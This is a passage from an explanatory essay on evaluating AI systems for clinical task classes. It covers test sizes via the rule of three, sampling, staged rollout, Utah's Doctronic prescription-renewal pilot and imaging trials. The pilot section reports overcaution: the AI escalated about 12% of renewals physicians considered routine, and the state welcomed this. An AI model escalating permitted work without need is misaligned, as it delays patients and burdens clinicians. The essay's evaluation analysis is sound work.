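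In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this kind of assumption. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, from law questions to logic puzzles. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small model to predict these revisions and used it to check how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real language models.

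GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when spotting a right answer and spotting a wrong one counted equally. When spotting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 matched them worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The difference is slight, and people saw only one answer before revising their expectations, but the result suggests that people who see a strong model do well can expect too much of it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who trusts it with all of mathematics will get more wrong answers than someone who uses a weaker model for arithmetic alone.

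People also expect a model that solves hard problems to solve easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail it. The models made fewer errors on easier questions but, with few exceptions, still made some on the easiest. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers could fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but answer correctly when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =".

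A 2023 field experiment measured how this unevenness can affect work. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 758 management consultants did realistic assignments with or without GPT-4. On a product-development assignment, those with GPT-4 were about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case where the decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The researchers called the uneven boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

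These models are all old now, but later ones still have odd gaps in their abilities, though the gaps change. In 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* found that reasoning models could fail on famous puzzles that had been rewritten to be trivial. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual problems, such as counting the regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine right (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Simple prompts from Kelly and colleagues showed that some gaps remained in November 2026.

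Consistency is improving, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often on repeated attempts. Only one of its benchmarks, a set of health questions called HealthBench, showed no clear gain.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it is reliable. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied widely even across different predictions from the same dataset, so it recommends validating each prediction task separately. The clinic should therefore test thyroid renewals as their own task class, because they depend on a blood test in a way that most blood-pressure renewals do not.

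### Predicting from a task's demands

Testing every task class takes a lot of work, so the clinic wants to know beforehand which ones are worth testing. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that compares what a task requires with what a model can do. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

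The model under test then answers about 16,000 rated questions. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it gets half of the questions right. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2.

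The researchers trained a small statistical model on the ratings and on how hard each answer is to guess, to make predictions more accurate. Its AUROC for predicting success, averaged over 15 language models, was 0.84 on questions similar to those it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the language model gets right and one it gets wrong, the statistical model has a one-in-four chance of ranking the wrong one as more likely to succeed.

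Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions. Either way, the predictions are good enough for choosing which task classes to test first, but not for admitting one without a test. A new task class in a clinic is also more like a new benchmark than a familiar one.

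### Asking the model

The clinic could also ask the model whether it can do the task, but the answer is a poor guide if the model hasn't been trained to judge its own ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

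Training helps a model judge which problems it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched that record. They measured success by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to both choices. Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and the model solved problems as well as before.

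The skill partly carried over to new kinds of task. After Qwen3-4B was trained on science questions alone, its score on programming problems rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Its choices also reflected its own ability, not just the general difficulty of the problems, since they tracked its own success rate more closely than they tracked another model's.

This could warn a clinic about a new task class, because a model that would decline half of the thyroid renewals is probably not ready for them. But Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if any one of five attempts was right. A model that renewed a prescription correctly only once in five tries would be dangerous, so a clinic would need a much stricter definition. It would also need to check the model's choices against real results, which again requires testing.

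### How many cases without an error?

Suppose the model handles n test cases and makes no errors. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

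p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Drug regulators rely on it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, because seeing no cases does not mean there is no risk.

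The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. For 99%, it becomes 4.6. If the model makes one error, the clinic needs more cases to reach the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases with no errors, 95% confidence | Cases with no errors, 99% confidence | Cases with one error, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | about 47,000 |

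The more harm an error does, the lower the error rate must be. For appointment letters, 59 letters without an error would rule out an error rate of 5%. Even at that rate, if receptionists caught 90% of the errors, the rest would do only $500 of harm per 1,000 letters.

Opioid renewals need far more evidence. These figures use the earlier assumptions that one uncaught error in 100 kills the patient and that the pharmacy catches one error in five. To keep the risk of death for a patient who renews monthly within HSE's limit of one in 10,000 a year, the model's error rate must be below about one in 960. Showing that takes nearly 2,900 cases without an error. If a pharmacist reviews every renewal and catches 90% of the errors, the model's error rate can be as high as one in 120, and about 360 cases are enough. Showing that the risk meets HSE's "broadly acceptable" level without that review would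 take almost 290,000 cases.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error, even though that rate is half the 1% limit. A longer test that allows some errors rejects fewer of them. With 2,000 cases and a maximum of 12 errors, a model at 0.5% has about an 80% chance of passing, while one at 1% has about a 4% chance. However, the clinic has to check nearly seven times as many cases.

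The evaluator must also fix the number of cases in advance. If the evaluator restarts the count after every error and stops at the first run of 299 correct answers, even a model with a 5% error rate will eventually pass.

### What counts as a case

The rule of three requires independent cases. Ten requests from each of 30 patients provide less evidence than one request from each of 300 patients, because a model that misreads a patient's record may repeat the error in all ten of that patient's requests. Running one request 300 times provides no evidence about other requests.

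Repeated runs do reveal whether a model sometimes fails to finish a job. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on a medical assessment job. Several made no mistakes when they finished but failed entirely on at least one run. A clinic that ran its test only once could easily have picked one of these models. The clinic should repeat the test over several days, with the settings it will use for patients, and count any unfinished run as a failure.

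Where a task has many steps, the case should be the whole task, since errors accumulate over long tasks, as software developers have found.

### Harms too rare to test for

Testing becomes impractical when a harm must be extremely rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years, and by then its software would be long out of date. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours without one, or more than 340,000 years for a single plane.

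Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if people know nothing else about a program, a long record without failure gives it only about an even chance of running for as long again without one. The same is true of separate cases. If every error rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the test, then after n cases without an error, the chance that the next n are also free of errors is

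(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

which is close to one half for any large n. A clinic that has seen 3,000 faultless renewals and plans to let the model do 3,000 more should not be surprised by an error.

The clinic can run fewer trials if it has other reasons for confidence. It can count wrong prescriptions, which are much more common than deaths, and estimate how many of them would kill, though that estimate needs its own evidence. It can also use code to block the worst outcomes. If the renewal software rejects every dose above a fixed maximum, the clinic needs to test only a few lines of code and the list of maximum doses, rather than run 30,000 trials to learn how often the model would exceed them. If neither approach is possible and the harm is severe, no feasible test can justify letting the model act alone.

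### Choosing the test cases

A test measures the error rate for the mix of cases in it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testers who count correctly will measure an accuracy of 94% if they use 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if they use 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there is 90.7%.

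Wiesbrock's solution is to add probabilities to the operational design domain (ODD). He developed it for systems such as driverless trains, but a clinic could follow the same steps:

1. List the features of a request that could affect accuracy, such as its format, its language, the patient's age and the number of other drugs. Divide each into classes.
2. Estimate how often each class occurs and how the features are connected. Older patients, for instance, usually take more drugs.
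3. Have software draw combinations of classes at random, in proportion to how often they should occur.
4. Find or write a request that fits each combination, and run the model on it.

A class is narrow enough when the model is about equally likely to fail on any case in it. Nobody can know this exactly, but Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even a rough model of how often each combination occurs worked better than combinatorial testing, which covers the combinations but ignores their frequency.

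A clinic with good records can instead draw past requests at random, which is easier and automatically gives the right mix, including features nobody thought to list. Wiesbrock's method is more useful when there are no records, or when the clinic wants to reuse somebody else's test. Suppose a vendor tested 500 typed requests and 500 photographed ones, found error rates of 1% and 9%, and advertises an average of 5%. A clinic where 90% of requests are typed can expect 1.8%, while one where 60% are photographs can expect 5.8%. These estimates are less certain than one would expect from a test of 1,000 requests, because one half of the data now counts for more than the other.

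A representative sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 3% of patients are pregnant, a random sample of 299 requests will include about nine from pregnant patients. Even if the model gets all nine right, its error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 28%. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so the clinic must either collect about 300 requests from pregnant patients or exclude them from the ODD. Extra cases from a rare group don't distort the overall result if the clinic gives them less weight when it calculates the average.

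### Admitting a task class in stages

Past requests cannot show what happens once staff and patients start to rely on the model. The clinic can find out by giving the model more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah took this approach when it set review phases for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

| Stage | Who decides | What the clinic can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A pharmacist, who does not see the model's answer | The model's error rate on current requests | No evidence of how staff use its answers |
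| Review before release | A pharmacist, who sees the model's answer first | The errors she catches and the time she needs | She may approve errors |
| Review afterwards | The model; a pharmacist checks every decision within a day | Errors that occur when nobody steps in first | Some errors do harm before she finds them |
| Spot checks | The model; a pharmacist checks a random sample | Large changes in the error rate | Small rises can go unnoticed for months |

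Running the model silently puts no patient at risk, because its answers have no effect. If the clinic gets 300 thyroid renewals a week, it can collect 3,000 in ten weeks. The pharmacist's decisions serve as the answer key, but she also makes mistakes. If she errs on 2% of requests, a perfect model would disagree with her on 2% of them. A second pharmacist should therefore settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. The second pharmacist should also decide a sample of the cases where the model and the first pharmacist agreed, in case both were wrong.

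In the second stage, the clinic can use planted errors and blind second decisions to test whether the pharmacist catches errors as often as it had assumed. If she catches far fewer than 90%, the task class may have to stay at this stage even if the model's error rate looks low.

Reviewing decisions afterwards makes sense only if the clinic can still undo them. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong thyroid renewal before the patient collects it, or phone the patient the next day with little harm done. A day may be too late for an opioid, so the clinic could keep opioids at the second stage permanently. The clinic can set the highest stage for each task class before starting, and some classes never need to reach the last one.

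Spot checks take little work but are easy to overrate. In a random sample of 60 renewals a week, the pharmacist has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the error rate has jumped to 5%, but only a 26% chance if the rate is 0.5%. A month without an error in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the model is performing well.

The main objection to this method is that it is slow. A rare task class with 20 requests a week would need almost three years to produce 3,000 cases, and the clinic would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The clinic could pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same model and instructions, weighting the results for differences between their patients. Otherwise, it has to accept a looser limit on errors or keep a person in charge of those requests.

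### When the evidence expires

Test results apply to a particular model, with particular instructions and tools, on a particular mix of cases. Any of these can change after the clinic has admitted a task class. The mix may shift if the clinic takes on a nursing home's patients or a new app makes it easy to send photographs. At the error rates in the vendor's test, a rise in photographs from 10% to 40% of requests would increase the clinic's overall error rate from 1.8% to 4.2%, even with the same model. The right answers can also change. If a new guideline lowers the safe dose of a drug, a model that follows the old guideline will start to make errors on requests it used to get right.

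Updates to the model can matter even more. Yang and colleagues measured whether teaching a model to judge its own ability alters that ability. They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trained the model to output only its decision about whether to solve a problem or pass it on. After the simpler training, which was meant to make the model more cautious, Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its original performance on mathematics.

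The reinforcement-learning versions were almost unchanged. Averaged over eight comparisons, the update changed whether a model could solve a problem in 4.5% of cases, less than the 5.4% disagreement expected between repeated tests of an unchanged model. So some updates are harmless, but the clinic cannot tell which from the developer's description. Small changes to the instructions can also matter, as they did when Salem and colleagues asked a model to reason step by step.

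The clinic should therefore ask its vendor for a fixed version of the model and for notice before any change. It should keep its test cases and their correct answers, so that it can run each new version on the same 3,000 requests. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one on 2,970 of them, the clinic already knows whether those decisions are right, and a pharmacist needs to check only the other 30. Some cases should be new each time, because a case is no longer a fair test once a developer has adjusted the instructions to fix a failure on it. For a dangerous task class, the new version should also go through silent running again. The approval could expire after a set time even if nothing has changed, as in Hsu and colleagues' profiles for banks.

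Between updates, the clinic needs rules for when to narrow the model's scope, written before anything goes wrong. It might do so when:

- the model makes an error severe enough to kill or permanently injure a patient, whether or not somebody caught it
- errors in the spot checks exceed a set number
- the mix of requests moves well away from the mix in the test
- the model starts to defer many more requests, or the pharmacist to overrule it more often
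- the vendor or the clinic changes the model, its instructions or its tools
- the pharmacist's queue grows so long that she can no longer do the reviews the stage requires.

The error limit in the second rule should allow for chance. If the clinic admitted thyroid renewals at an error rate of 0.5%, it should expect about three errors in 600 spot checks over ten weeks. A limit of eight would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the true rate had risen to 2%, the clinic would have about a 91% chance of reaching the limit, but only after ten weeks. By then the model would have handled 3,000 renewals and made about 60 errors. Because of this delay, a single severe error should be enough to act on.

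Narrowing the scope usually means going back a stage. After a month of bad spot-check results, the pharmacist can return to reviewing thyroid renewals before release while the clinic looks for the cause. If the errors all involve photographs, the clinic can exclude photographs and leave typed requests alone. Either step immediately gives the pharmacist more work, so the clinic has to keep some of her time free, or it will find it hard to take the model off any task.

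## What has scoping achieved in medicine?

The closest real counterpart to the clinic's renewal system is in Utah. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 each through an AI system made by Doctronic. Utah reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule to let a company test a product under supervision. Federal law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions either, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

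### The limits on Doctronic's system

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* limits Doctronic's AI system to 192 drugs. Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The drugs range from vitamin E and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, heart drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The system may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a prescription for a controlled substance.

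A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medication.
2. Software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests she needs. It also asks about allergies and other medications.
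4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The patient or the pharmacist who receives the renewal can request escalation to a physician at any point. The system must also escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. It must do the same when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but the agreement does not give those thresholds. Ordinary code can compare two doses, but judging whether a patient's answers suggest a complication depends on the same AI that is deciding about the renewal.

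The agreement also sets three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Schedule B, the company's proposal, names several benchmarks for these phases, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often a renewal reaches the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of them, so the signed terms don't specify how many disagreements would stop the system from advancing to the next phase.

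Even an error-free first phase would have been weak evidence. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 1.2%. The 250 patients could also have been spread over 192 drugs, five of which act on blood clotting. If patients had asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven renewals would have been for those five, and finding no errors in so few would be consistent with an error rate of more than a third.

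The state later dealt with part of this problem. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 renewals within that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the agreement, physicians have to check 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance. But a class can still contain both easier and more difficult renewals. The metabolic class includes allopurinol, for gout, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose proper dose depends on a blood test, so 250 good renewals in that class could include very few of the more difficult levothyroxine renewals.

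### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. For 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following numbers.

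| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (280 requests) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought escalation unnecessary |

On first judgment, physicians saw a reason for caution in 258 of these requests. The AI escalated 193 of them (75%) and missed the other 65. It was much less likely to escalate requests that physicians thought it could have renewed, but it still escalated 87 of those 742 (12%). The office welcomed this overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

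Doctronic has cited a higher figure, 97% agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains how the reviewers reached it. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Under this counting method, the AI would have caught about 90% of the doubtful requests.

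Slides from the State of Utah offer a better defence of the first figure. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the 9% must reflect ordinary disagreement between physicians. But these physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about something important, they might not have noticed. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no silent phase in which physicians decide without the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate.

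Later figures show lower coverage. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them: patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%, compared with 72% in the May results. The two percentages probably count different things. Many people may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, and none of those requests would have led to a recommendation.

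Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI each time. The rate is just over 2% if all 13 were among the roughly 600 renewals the AI completed, and lower if reviewers looked at more. A flag does not mean that anyone was harmed. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so a physician would normally have stopped a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Doctronic reports no adverse events. By October the state had asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

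About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its public progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

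The pilot has therefore mainly tested an AI that prepares renewals for a physician to approve. The pilot's limits on scope appear to have kept serious errors from reaching patients so far, but requiring a physician to approve every renewal would achieve much of that even without those limits. Little is known about how safe the system is without the physician.

### Is a renewal a routine task?

The design assumes that renewals are a low-risk class of task. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disputed this in a letter of April 20. It argued that each renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that assessment may spend years on a treatment that no longer suits them. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and recommended suspending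 it immediately.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and declined to suspend the pilot. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, that the AI had to ask about the things the board listed, and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. Its main reason was that a physician was still approving every renewal. That justified letting the first phase continue, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which a physician would review renewals afterwards or not at all.

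In August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made the objection more precise in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They noted that nothing in the public materials shows that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or physician's notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Suppose a patient's kidneys have weakened since her last renewal. A blood test has shown this, but nobody has explained the result to her. Her diabetes drug, metformin, may now be unsafe at the old dose. She tells the AI truthfully that she feels well and has had her blood test. The photograph of the bottle matches the dispensing record, and the system finds no conflicts, so it renews the drug.

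A higher confidence threshold would not help with this request, because every fact available to the AI supports renewal. A physician who reviews only what the AI collected would approve it too, so the case would count as agreement. The state could measure such errors by obtaining full medical records for a random sample of approved renewals and asking physicians to decide them again.

Utah's office had already considered the problem in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated May 6. It agreed that a full health record can reveal laboratory trends, new diagnoses and a recent pregnancy, none of which a dispensing record reliably shows. But it argued that many human renewals are made with no more information. A busy practice may have one clinician approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Most states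 also let pharmacists supply an emergency refill, which can last 30 days in Utah, when they cannot reach the prescriber.

The office conceded that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Long-term illness, which Doctronic's system is for, is also where a patient's history matters most. The memorandum set out three options:

- **Require a record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record, or after she agreed to a free video appointment.
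- **Encourage one.** Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or having the appointment, and ask patients who declined for their reasons.
- **Change nothing.**

The office chose the second option. A strict requirement would have shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help, because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A renewal based on incomplete information may well be safer than no renewal for someone who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets. But if a patient already has a doctor, the $4 renewal may replace an appointment at which that doctor would have noticed a change in the patient's condition. The same limits can therefore make some patients safer and others less safe, and the pilot's published results do not separate these groups.

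The office also argued that records matter less because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to square with the list itself, which includes levothyroxine and, for heart failure, sacubitril with valsartan. Both need blood tests to be used safely, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The memorandum itself goes on to propose laboratory checks for several others:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
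|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every renewal; escalate on any warning sign; require current laboratory values and a physician visit at about 90 days, then a physician's review twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
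| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days |

These conditions are a large improvement on a single list with one set of rules. They bring each drug closer to being its own task class, and they address the unseen data by requiring that the data exist before a renewal. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets. The office also asked Doctronic to delete a clause from its terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

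### Scope creep

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. In the same journal, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she meant that a vendor may be able to change an AI system significantly after an organisation has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

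Doctronic's scope could grow in at least two ways. The company hopes to add drugs that it first left out for safety, such as injectable diabetes treatments, which would be visible because the list of drugs is public. It can also adjust the system to approve more of the requests it now escalates to a physician. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" in this way after reviewers found many escalations too cautious. This change wouldn't appear on the list. Of the 280 escalations in the example, reviewers thought 87 unnecessary and 193 justified, and a looser threshold would probably let the AI approve some of both. Results from before the change would be weak evidence of how well the AI handles those cases.

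The review itself can shrink too. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients in the second phase, while Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. The discrepancy may be only a misunderstanding, but under Fierce Healthcare's description, physicians would check 100 of those patients' renewals instead of 1,000.

The programme has already moved beyond renewals. Gerke and colleagues predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the pilot could lead to AI that issues first prescriptions, as quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Within months, Utah approved such a system, Nolla Health's app, which is allowed to diagnose acne from a questionnaire and a face scan and prescribe creams for it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*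 that this pilot and two other new ones could eventually provide medications or care plans without human review. The other two are August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises. Neither had begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The newer agreements have generally been narrower or more exact than Doctronic's. Legion Health, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved after Doctronic, renews only psychiatric drugs. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the details of Nolla's phases.

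| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Prescribe creams for acne |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, injectables | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | Tablets, severe acne, pregnancy, patients under 18 |
| Physicians review before release | First 250 renewals in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
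| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to 500 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

Legion's first mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, so Doctronic's system would have failed it at either 91% or 97% agreement. Nolla's lower mark makes sense if a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong antidepressant. It is also easier to reach by luck, because a system with five disagreements in 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Doctronic's system covers the widest range of drugs, some of them much more dangerous than an acne cream, but its signed agreement sets no such mark.

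Expansion is not necessarily scope creep in Mello's sense. Nolla went through its own review, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the services described in Nolla's proposal, for 12 months. The office says it demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. It has also narrowed Doctronic's permissions since the launch. But it approved a move from renewals to first prescriptions before it had robust evidence that AI renewals benefited anyone. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so Nolla's app might still count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. That depends partly on the app's intended use.

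### Scope set case by case in imaging

An allowlist specifies in advance which drugs an AI may renew. In medical imaging, software can instead score every scan, and the score determines how much human attention the scan receives. The best evidence for this approach comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women having routine mammograms to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

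Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers between screenings. These interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. The interim results had already shown that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

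This trial is much stronger evidence than the Utah results, because the comparison was randomised and an interval cancer appears whether or not a reviewer agreed with the software. The trial also measured radiologists and software working together, so the result already includes the effect of any over-reliance on a low score. The increase in detection is harder to interpret than the number of interval cancers, because some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing which scans needed two readers and how much came from the marks on the images.

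In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, studied decision referral, an approach that gives the software more authority. The software clears a scan without a radiologist if it classifies the scan as normal with high confidence, and it refers uncertain scans to a radiologist. If it classifies a scan as suspicious with high confidence but the radiologist has called it normal, it prompts the radiologist to look again.

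On German screening data, the software was less accurate than the average radiologist when it had to judge every scan. When it judged only the 63% of scans it was confident about and a radiologist read the rest, the two together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the healthy women than the radiologist alone. A model can therefore be less accurate than the person it works with and still improve the result, provided its confidence score identifies the cases it handles well. A clinic that rejected every model with a lower average accuracy than its staff would miss this improvement.

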